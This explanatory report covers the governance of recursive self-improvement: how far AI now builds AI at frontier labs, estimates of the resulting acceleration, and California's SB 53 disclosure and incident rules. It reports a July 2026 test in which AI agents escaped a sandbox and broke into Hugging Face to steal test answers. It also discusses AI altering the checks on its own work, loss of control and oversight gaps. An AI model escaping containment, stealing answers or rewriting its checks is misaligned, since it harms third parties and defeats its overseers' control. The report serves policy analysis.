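# Governance of Recursive Self-Improvement: What Law and Company Policy Require When AI Builds AI

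## What is recursive self-improvement, and what is said to be missing from the rules?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which in turn help build the next ones. For decades people could only speculate about it, but it now describes, at least in part, how the frontier labs work. These companies, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models and use their own models to write code, run experiments and prepare data for later ones. The laws, technical standards and company policies that bear on this work are mostly very new. In February 2026, the American policy writer Dean Ball named four things he found missing from them.

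### Good's argument and its weak step

The idea goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, in which the mathematician Irving John Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He added, in a sentence quoted in Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that the machine would be built in the twentieth century.

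The step from "could design a better machine" to "explosion" is the weak one. It holds only if machines get better at making improvements faster than further improvements get harder to make. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), which Ball published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, sets out both sides. The case against an explosion is that returns in AI often diminish. Ten times the computing power might raise a model's reliability from 90 to 99 percent, and the next tenfold increase might raise it only from 99 to 99.9. The case for an explosion is that labs keep finding ways to get more from the same chips. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put those gains at about 400 percent a year with human researchers. If the gains grew in proportion to the number of researchers, an automated workforce ten times as large would bring 4,000 percent. If people had already found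 most of the worthwhile improvements, Ball estimated, the figure might rise only to 480 percent.

Good also imagined a machine that becomes better than people at everything all at once. The labs' current models have uneven abilities. They write excellent code but are less good at choosing research problems, so AI can start helping to improve AI long before any machine meets Good's definition. As a result, the term is used inconsistently. Some companies count any contribution by AI to improving a model as recursive self-improvement, while others count only the fully autonomous kind, according to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), an Associated Press article. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Under the broader definition, recursive self-improvement is years old, since engineers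 have long used one generation of models to help write the code behind the next.

The word "self" is also misleading. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, treats the whole concept as speculative and asks what the "self" is. A forum thread, *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, distinguishes an AI that rewrites its own workings while keeping its memories and goals from an AI that does a researcher's job and trains a different, better model. The labs are doing the second. A plainer name for this is "automated AI research", which means AI doing research and engineering on AI systems, with any degree of human involvement. An AI-engineered system is one that other AI systems largely designed, coded, trained or evaluated.

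### Three cases

Suppose a lab uses a model, A, internally while staff prepare its successor, B. To train B, they need a program that runs across thousands of chips, feeds B data, measures its errors and adjusts its weights, which are the numbers that make up the model. With a faster program, the lab can train B for less money or train a larger B for the same money.

When AI assists, it serves as a better tool in a human workflow. A researcher notices a slow routine, asks A for a faster version, reads and tests the result, and adds it to the program. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes that observers disagree about the significance of such use. Some see it as mundane, much like the move from machine code to modern programming languages, while others see the early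 stages of Good's loop.

When AI does most of the research under human direction, the researcher sets a goal, such as making a program faster without changing its results, and fixes the tests for success. The AI rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again, perhaps hundreds of times. The researcher then approves the best version and picks the next goal. Anthropic gives each new model a small version of this task, which is to speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times faster, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic cautions against reading the 52-fold figure as a speed-up of real training.

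No person takes part in the closed loop. Model A picks training speed as the problem to work on, writes the code, judges whether the gain is real, puts the change into model B's training program, and starts the run. Model B later does the same for model C.

| | Chooses the problem | Writes and runs the code | Judges the result | Adopts the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assists | Researcher | Researcher, with help from A | Researcher | Researcher |
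| AI does most of the research | Researcher | A | Fixed tests, then researcher | Researcher |
| Closed loop | A | A | A | A |

The table combines two things that can change independently: how much of the work AI does and who checks it. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) measures the first by listing more than sixty tasks in a frontier lab's research and rating each from 0, where AI adds nothing, through 2 ("assists"), 3 ("collaborates") and 4 ("leads") to 5 ("autonomous"). *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) examines who validates the improvement. In nearly all of the 1,250 papers it surveys, a person still audits what an automatic signal has approved. A lab could therefore score 5 on every coding task and remain well short of a closed loop, because people still choose the goals and approve the results.

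Chen and colleagues also distinguish systems that improve against a fixed outside test from systems that can change the test as well. This matters for control because if A can rewrite the check that decides whether B's training still gives correct results, a program may appear faster because it skips something that nobody measures any more.

The labs say they are now in the middle case. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that the company aims to build an automated AI researcher. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that, for now, OpenAI's agents write code and run experiments, while people set priorities, assess results and decide what the company develops or deploys.

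### How a lab makes a frontier model

The work begins with design, when researchers decide what to change from the last model, such as its architecture or training method, and try their ideas on small models before committing to a large training run. AI can propose ideas and rank them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. According to Anthropic's account, which runs to May 2026, AI was still weak at choosing what to work on.

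Staff then prepare the data. They collect and filter text, and they build simulated tasks in which a model practises and receives a score. Labs already use models to filter training data and grade answers on a massive scale. One lab employee told the Georgetown workshop that he had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments, far more than he could have made by himself.

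Training comes next. A long, expensive run sets the model's weights, and further rounds shape its behaviour. Engineers write the code and watch for failures, and AI can do much of both. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it reported that its researchers had used Codex, its coding model, to monitor and debug the training run for that release, and that early versions had helped to improve the training of later ones. Model A's work on B's training program is a simplified version of this.

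In evaluation, staff test what the model can do, including anything dangerous, and whether it behaves as they intend. Here too, models can write the tests and mark the answers, which saves labour but means people rely on one AI system to assess another.

Next, the company may use the model internally. This is called internal deployment, whether or not the company ever releases the model. Toner and colleagues found that labs often use new models for AI research before the public gets them, so A can be speeding up B's training before any customer can use A. Release comes last, if at all, when the company offers the model to customers or publishes the weights.

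Real projects are less orderly than this. Epoch AI considered sorting its task list by stage of development but decided against it, partly because tasks such as writing code for experiments occur in several stages.

### Why rules tend to begin at release

Product regulation usually starts when a product goes on sale, for good practical reasons. A sale establishes a date, a version and a responsible seller, and most people the product might hurt encounter it only afterwards. Products in use also generate evidence. As sources of it, Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, list user reports, independent research, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors. They argue that AI rules adopted the assumptions behind this approach: that development and deployment happen at separate times, that risk comes from use outside the company, and that duties begin at market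 entry.

The European Union's AI Act has both kinds of trigger. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) contrasts "placing on the market", which means first making a system or model available on the Union market, with "putting into service", which, on the paper's reading, covers internal use. How far the Act covers internal deployment remains an open question, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025).

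Model A fits those assumptions poorly. It has no customers, so nobody outside the company files complaints about it. It may well run with fewer safeguards than a product would, because labs often keep "helpful-only" versions for research, which comply with any request. It may have permission to change code and launch training runs, which no customer's chatbot has. It may not have a fixed version to inspect, since staff can retrain and reconnect it continuously. A test at B's release might catch a subtle flaw that A introduced into B's training, but by then B may have spent months working on C. Kwon and Casper make this point by calling internal deployment "upstream" of external deployment.

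Toner and colleagues describe two ways in which automating AI research increases risk. People understand and control less of the research as AI does more of it, and they have less time to react as models improve faster. The most extreme outcome is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Chan and colleagues call the more immediate problem the "oversight gap", the difference between the oversight that the research needs and the oversight that it gets. Automation can narrow this gap, since AI agents leave detailed logs and researchers freed from coding have more time to check the work, but it can also widen the gap, since AI produces far more code than a person can read. Determining which effect is larger requires evidence, most of which is held inside the labs.

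Regulators sometimes step in before a product is sold. Kwon and Casper point to nuclear plants, where American inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and to medicines, whose makers must submit trial protocols to the Food and Drug Administration before and during testing. Regulators can find a reactor or a trial with patients in it, but they have no comparable sign that a company is using a model privately unless the company reports it.

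### Four kinds of rule

Rules differ in who writes them and what happens when someone breaks them. A statute is a law that a legislature passes and the state enforces. For example, a statute could forbid a lab to start training B until a named person had approved the code that A wrote. A technical standard specifies how to do something properly, such as which tests that code must pass. Expert bodies often write standards, but compliance is mandatory only when a statute, a regulator or a contract requires it.

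A disclosure duty requires a company to report its practices but does not dictate them. The lab would have to publish its method for checking A's code, but having one engineer glance at the code might be enough to satisfy the duty. A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company chooses to make and can usually withdraw. The most important are the labs' safety frameworks, published policies that identify dangerous model capabilities and set out what the lab will do when a model has them.

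Company accounts, which Ball uses as a comparison, show how the kinds fit together. American law requires listed companies to disclose their finances. A private non-profit body, supervised by a federal regulator, writes the accounting standards, and private auditors check companies' accounts against those standards. Without the auditors, companies would still have to disclose their finances, but the public could no longer tell whether the numbers were true.

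A voluntary rule can also become legally binding. OpenAI had published its safety framework voluntarily for more than two years when California's SB 53, a statute consisting largely of disclosure duties, took effect. Ball noted that the framework stayed the same but OpenAI now had a legal obligation to follow it.

### Ball's four-part claim

Ball made his claim in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, which the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also carries under the date of February 12, 2026. He wrote that "we predominantly rely on faith in the frontier labs" for the automation of AI research to go well, and gave four particulars:

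1. No safety or security standards exist for frontier models.
2. No cybersecurity rules exist for frontier labs or for data centres.
3. No requirements for explainability or testing exist for AI systems that other AI systems engineered.
4. No specific legal limits exist on how frontier labs may use the systems that recursive self-improvement produces.

Ball was denying that anyone had set substantive requirements, so a duty to disclose does not by itself prove him wrong. He cannot have meant that no law touched the subject, because he discussed SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act a few paragraphs later. A binding duty either to test AI-engineered systems or to explain them would refute the third part of his claim. The fourth part depends on the word "specific", because general law on fraud or negligence applies to a lab as it does to any other company.

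Ball thought automated research could, at the low end, produce noticeably better models every one to two months, instead of the three or four that labs had recently needed. At the high end, it could set off an intelligence explosion and, within a few months to a couple of years of starting in earnest, produce something people could credibly call superintelligence.

He expected something in between. He called the four things deficiencies of the status quo, but he did not support imposing such standards at that time.

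## How much of AI development do AI systems do now?

A regulator that didn't want to take the labs' word for it would need to know how much of the research AI does and how much faster models improve as a result. The labs publish a lot about the amount of work AI does, which is easy to count because agents leave logs and every change to a program has a recorded author. The speedup is much harder to measure because it requires comparing a lab's progress with the progress it would have made without AI, which nobody can observe.

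### What the labs count

Claude, Anthropic's model, writes more than 80 percent of the code that the company merges into its shared codebase. Tom's Hardware noted that Anthropic produced this figure itself, without an audit, and published it days after filing to go public. By the same account, the typical engineer merges eight times as much code as in the early 2020s. On the hardest and vaguest coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76 percent of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

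Code is only part of research. Anthropic estimated that, as of August 2026, AI "led" 26 percent of its research work on Epoch AI's scale. "Led" is one level below "autonomous", so a person is still involved in the task. The estimate also depends on judgement, because Anthropic has to decide where collaborating ends and leading begins, and two honest raters could classify the same work differently.

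The commentator Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the projection with approval in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The projection assumes that AI will take over the remaining tasks as readily as it did the ones it already leads.

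OpenAI sorted its agents' output by the phases on Epoch AI's task list, which run from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Output in every category grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at what researchers asked of them. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the successes needed at least one human intervention.

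OpenAI's best-known figure is that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August, up from less than one before June. The company added up how long its agents ran and converted the total into eight-hour days, so a researcher who leaves three agents running for eight hours each has used three agent-workdays, even if she discards everything they wrote. "Researcher" here includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

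Google DeepMind could truthfully publish either of two figures for AI's share of its coding work in September 2026, and readers would get opposite impressions depending on which it chose. AI made 91.3 percent of the lab's code changes, according to the Chinese outlet Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026). But only 11.9 percent of merge requests (proposals to add a change to the shared codebase) counted as "fully autonomous", which meant fewer than three rounds of human instruction.

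### Why a share of code is not a speed

Suppose a researcher spends 30 percent of her week writing code and the rest choosing experiments, waiting for chips and interpreting results. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, her old week's work takes about 0.74 of a week (0.70 + 0.30/8), so she gets 1.36 times as much done. Even if AI wrote all her code instantly, she would get only 1.43 times as much done. The parts of a process that haven't been sped up limit the speed of the whole, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

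The researcher in the example would merge only 1.36 times as much code as before, because she would have no use for more. If Anthropic's engineers really merge eight times as much, they use far more code for each piece of research, or their research has sped up considerably, or both. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, tried several standard economic models of this trade-off. In every model, the individual researcher sped up by a factor of more than two. The result assumes that code is as good and as concise as it used to be, and others at METR disagreed with the modelling and the conclusion. Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

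Another approach is to ask staff, but their answers are less reliable than one would hope. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI tools but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. This suggests that much of the extra work is less valuable. Even the value estimate may be too high, since Toner and colleagues cite a study in which AI slowed some developers down.

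In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic relied on a staff survey to argue that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and accepted the conclusion, but mostly because of other evidence. It objected that the survey had too few respondents and too coarse a set of answers, and that Anthropic had counted one missing reply as a "no". METR also objected that the argument considered only full automation, although AI could greatly speed up research before that point.

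### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best public evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR evaluators worked inside the company for about eleven weeks between August and October, putting in roughly the hours of two and a half full-time employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, the computing power used in training, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the analysis.

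The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared Anthropic's rate of progress on this index since October 2025 with its rate between March 2024 and October 2025. The recent rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That estimate depends heavily on the method and data used. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that the lower number may reflect Anthropic's earlier scores being too low, or its models being less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Overall, METR settled on "around twice" and said that it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. It also limited the claim to well-specified tasks with clear answers. Retellings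 tend to omit these limits. For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opened by stating without qualification that Anthropic is developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year ago.

An outsider could not have reached METR's figure using only released models. Mowshowitz points out that the public data also fit a simpler explanation, in which Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and the pace otherwise stayed the same. Anthropic's newer internal models do not fit that explanation, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

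METR guessed that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025 and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

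Unfortunately, the public can check these findings least. Outsiders can debate the 1.9 figure but have to take the 80 percent figure on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold anything that could speed up other developers. The cuts removed METR's reasons for crediting AI, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, and Mowshowitz notes that they also removed the analysis of bottlenecks. METR did publish a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the hidden material had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the argument.

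The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold at roughly a doubling of progress due to AI. In August, Anthropic's public Risk Report described the company's research as significantly faster because of AI but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). The private version was less definite. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that its central estimate was just under two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators and suggested that telling readers "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but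 thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### What the rate would have been without AI

If Anthropic's old rate of progress is set at 1, its new rate is 2. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, it contributes 0.8 and other causes contribute 0.2, so the rate without AI would have been 1.2. AI has therefore multiplied the company's pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7, rather than 2.

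This calculation treats the 80 percent as a share of the added speed. If the causes multiply each other instead, the rate without AI is 2 to the power of 0.2, or about 1.15, so the choice makes little difference. The dates matter more, because METR's 80 percent is for the current acceleration, while the benchmark estimate covers the whole year since October 2025, including the months when other causes probably did more. The 1.2 is best taken as a rough figure for autumn 2026.

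Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks that 80 percent is too high an estimate of AI's share. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a lab whose researchers have more ideas to test has good reason to buy more chips. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute means the computing power for experiments. To double progress through labour alone, AI would have to make the researchers about 3.5 times as productive. If the lab also doubles its experimental compute, AI only has to make them twice as productive. After accounting for the added chips, Tadepalli puts AI's share below half.

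| New rate of progress (old rate = 1) | Rate without AI, if AI caused 80% of the extra | Rate without AI, if AI caused 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2 |

METR's finding about training compute does not refute this objection, because the chips that run experiments are a separate input from the chips that train the final model. One could reply that Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made them worth buying, so AI still caused the speed-up indirectly. The distinction matters to regulators because, if experiments need chips in proportion to the number of ideas, limiting research compute would slow automated research even if nobody could limit the AI itself, as Tadepalli concludes.

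Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, starts from the same doubling and estimates how much faster researchers must be working to produce it. Progress comes from better software and from more training compute. If each had supplied half of the earlier growth and only the software sped up, software progress would have to triple to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times for the software speedup. Software progress needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of the software speedup, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra raises the estimate to around ten times.

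Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the calculated ten. The match is weak support because people judge their own productivity badly. The calculation also assumes that compute grows at its old pace, and any extra chips of the kind Tadepalli describes would lower the estimate.

### Where the acceleration does not show up

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI was already writing most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

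In an interview published on November 29, seven weeks or less after that report, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This sounds quite different from the report, but the two statements can both be true. Kavukcuoglu was using the term in its broad sense, in which AI helps scientists design, train and debug the next model. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a lab may need increasing help from AI just to maintain its old rate of progress. In that case, progress would be much slower without AI, even though it is no faster than last year. Something may also have changed in the autumn, and the lab's index for October and November would help show whether it did.

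Epoch AI reported in August 2026 that it had found no acceleration in its own benchmarks. This conflicts with METR's result less than it seems to, because METR studied one company, had data on models that the public had not seen, and included two more months. METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it added other developers, and a change of that size is easy to miss in noisy data. Anthropic has probably sped up, but the amount could be small or very large. Nobody has shown that the whole industry has doubled its pace.

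### Why the experts disagree, and what they would measure

Toner and colleagues found that participants at the Georgetown workshop in July 2025 repeatedly misunderstood each other because they had different pictures of how automation proceeds. In one, AI does a growing fraction of the research, each gain speeds up the next, and the boost to productivity rises from 20 percent to tenfold and then a thousandfold. A second picture starts the same way, but the acceleration dies out because each further improvement requires too much research to sustain it. Others expected Amdahl's law to hold for a whole lab, so that the tasks AI cannot do, such as inventing research programmes or running data centres, would limit the pace of progress. The last group thought that progress might be very fast, but that the work would keep expanding to require new kinds of contribution that only people could make.

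New data may not settle this disagreement, because each side can explain away the other's evidence. If AI takes over more tasks, one side sees a self-reinforcing process, while the other sees AI using up the tasks that are easy to specify and grade. The same objection applies to METR's result, since it concerns well-specified tasks. Data can still show that particular forecasts were wrong. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

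Participants did agree on collecting better indicators. Toner and colleagues list, among others, the gap between the models a lab uses internally and those it has released, the size of the tasks researchers delegate to AI, and the compute a lab needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If the compute needed starts to fall faster, the lab's methods are improving faster, whether people or AI systems wrote the code.

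Chan and colleagues, in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose metrics for the effects of automation as well as its extent, including several that cannot be worked out from the percentage of merged code written by AI. One is the capital share of research spending, which is the fraction spent on computing and other capital rather than on people. A rising share would suggest that machines are replacing labour, though it could also mean that chips have become more expensive. Another is how researchers divide their time, which would show where the bottleneck has moved, for example to checking AI's output or waiting for chips. The paper also proposes counting incidents in which AI systems subvert the research they are working on, and tracking whether capabilities advance faster than safety work and whether oversight keeps up.

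A regulator would mostly have to ask companies to share such numbers voluntarily. In January 2026, Toner and colleagues described the public evidence as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary" releases by the companies, and noted that the first transparency laws did not focus on research automation. OpenAI has since argued that the law should require it and its competitors to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. American securities law is a partial exception, because it makes a company that sells shares to the public disclose material risks. Anthropic's filing, as Cotra reports, warned investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Nearly all the other figures are public because a lab chose to publish them or give METR access.

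## What do US laws require of a lab that uses AI to build AI?

California was the first American state to require some of this disclosure. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, but neither applies until January 1, 2027.

### Which developers SB 53 covers

The Act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. Most duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", whose corporate group had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

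The Act applies once a lab starts training a model, so it covers the lab and its use of the model even if the lab never offers the model to a customer. California therefore avoided the assumption, criticised by Kwon and Casper, that duties begin when a model enters the market.

The computing threshold suits automated research less well. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, but the Act does not mention the computing power A uses to do research, so that apparently does not count towards B's total. More efficient training could also take B out of the definition of a frontier model. If B would need 5 × 10^26 operations today and A found a way to train it ten times as efficiently, B would need only 5 × 10^25, and the duties for frontier models would no longer apply to it, however capable it was. The legislature anticipated some of this and required California's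 Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, but only the legislature can adopt them.

### What the framework must contain

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It has to describe the lab's approach to ten topics:

1. using national, international and industry standards
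2. setting capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing for them
3. applying safeguards based on the results
4. reviewing those safeguards before releasing a model or using it "extensively internally"
5. using outside assessors
6. updating the framework
7. securing unreleased model weights
8. responding to incidents
9. making sure that staff follow the framework
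10. managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight

The Act never mentions AI that builds AI, but its provisions on internal use may cover it. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* argues that experiments in recursive self-improvement count as internal use. That seems right, since the Act doesn't distinguish between using a model to answer staff emails and using it to write another model's training code.

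However, the Act specifies only the topics a developer must address. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains that the bill prescribes no particular standards and that developers need only say "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks. A lab could satisfy the Act by promising that an engineer will read every change A makes to B's training code, or only one change in a thousand. No official has to approve the lab's plan, or approve B's training run before it starts.

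The Act does require a lab to keep its written commitments. This gives labs a reason to promise little, because a lab that commits to reading every change breaks the law when it misses one. A lab can also weaken its commitments later without anyone's consent, as long as it publishes any material change to them, with a justification, within 30 days.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did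 it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes lawful federal government activity and information already publicly available from other sources.

The law therefore covers loss of control, though the Act does not define "control". The definition fits sudden disasters better than the gradual loss of understanding that Toner and colleagues warn of. Suppose A introduces a flaw into B's training. The risk counts if the lab can foresee B escaping the lab's control and causing mass casualties, but probably not if the lab can foresee only that nobody there will be able to explain how B works any more.

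### What the public and the state get to read

A lab must publish a transparency report on B by the day it releases B. In the report, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The report must also list the languages B supports, but it need not disclose that another AI system wrote B's training code. If the lab keeps A to itself, it need not publish a transparency report on A, because the Act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party.

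Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the lab chooses, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page gives developers a way to submit these summaries. Of all the duties in the Act, this one is the most likely to give a government information about automated research, but very few people will see the summaries. The state's public records law does not apply to them, and the office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The Act lets officials forward incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but it has no such provision for the summaries. An earlier draft of the Act would have made the internal risk assessments public.

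*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that this kind of duty also gives a lab an incentive to assess less if the lab has to report only the assessments it carries out and no law sets a minimum for them. SB 53 limits this a little by requiring the lab's framework to describe how it assesses internal use, but the lab writes that framework itself.

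### Which incidents a lab must report

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The Act recognises four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
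- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- People lose control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, one of them unreleased. The test ran in a sandbox, a computing environment without internet access. AI agents running on the models exploited a previously unknown software flaw, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

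Nobody was hurt, so only the deception category could apply. Arnold and Llerena found each part of it arguable. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may just have used every available means to solve the task. OpenAI had designed the test to provoke hacking, but not an attack on a real company. The requirement of a materially increased catastrophic risk was the hardest to meet, because the damage was limited. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, was less hesitant, telling a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting.

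This result is partly due to a change late in the drafting process, when legislators narrowed some categories of incident to events that cause harm. An earlier version might have covered the escape. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has since asked for a stronger law. The gap matters for automated research because model A could break out of its sandbox and tamper with B's training without hurting anyone. The lab would then have to report the event only if it concluded that A had been deceptive and that the risk of catastrophe had materially risen. It might not know this without the kind of investigation that a report is supposed to prompt.

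### Whistleblowers and penalties

The state makes no routine inspections, so it relies heavily on employees to report problems. SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not retaliate against them for reporting a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to prevent such reports. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, their managers, or colleagues with power to investigate, but the Act does not list journalists or outside evaluators as recipients.

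A large developer must also run an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to the person who reported a concern, and pass the reports to its officers and directors each quarter. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way anyway. This protection covers only a narrow group of employees. An engineer who runs A's coding agents and notices that A has stopped logging its changes may not be a covered employee, although California's general whistleblower law would still protect a report that the lab had broken the Act. Earlier drafts of SB 53 covered contractors, but the final law does not.

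The maximum penalty under the Act is $1 million per violation, a tenth of the maximum in an earlier draft. That is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so an outside group that thinks a lab has broken its framework can publicise the claim but cannot sue under the Act.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

One such claim came about a month after the Act took effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the coding model whose early versions had helped with its training. It was the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. Within 24 hours, The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53.

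*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the argument over the framework's wording. For models with High cybersecurity capability, the framework called for special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards.

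OpenAI replied that this misread the framework. It said the safeguards applied only when High cybersecurity capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. The company conceded that the framework was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report it published with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. It had relied on proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

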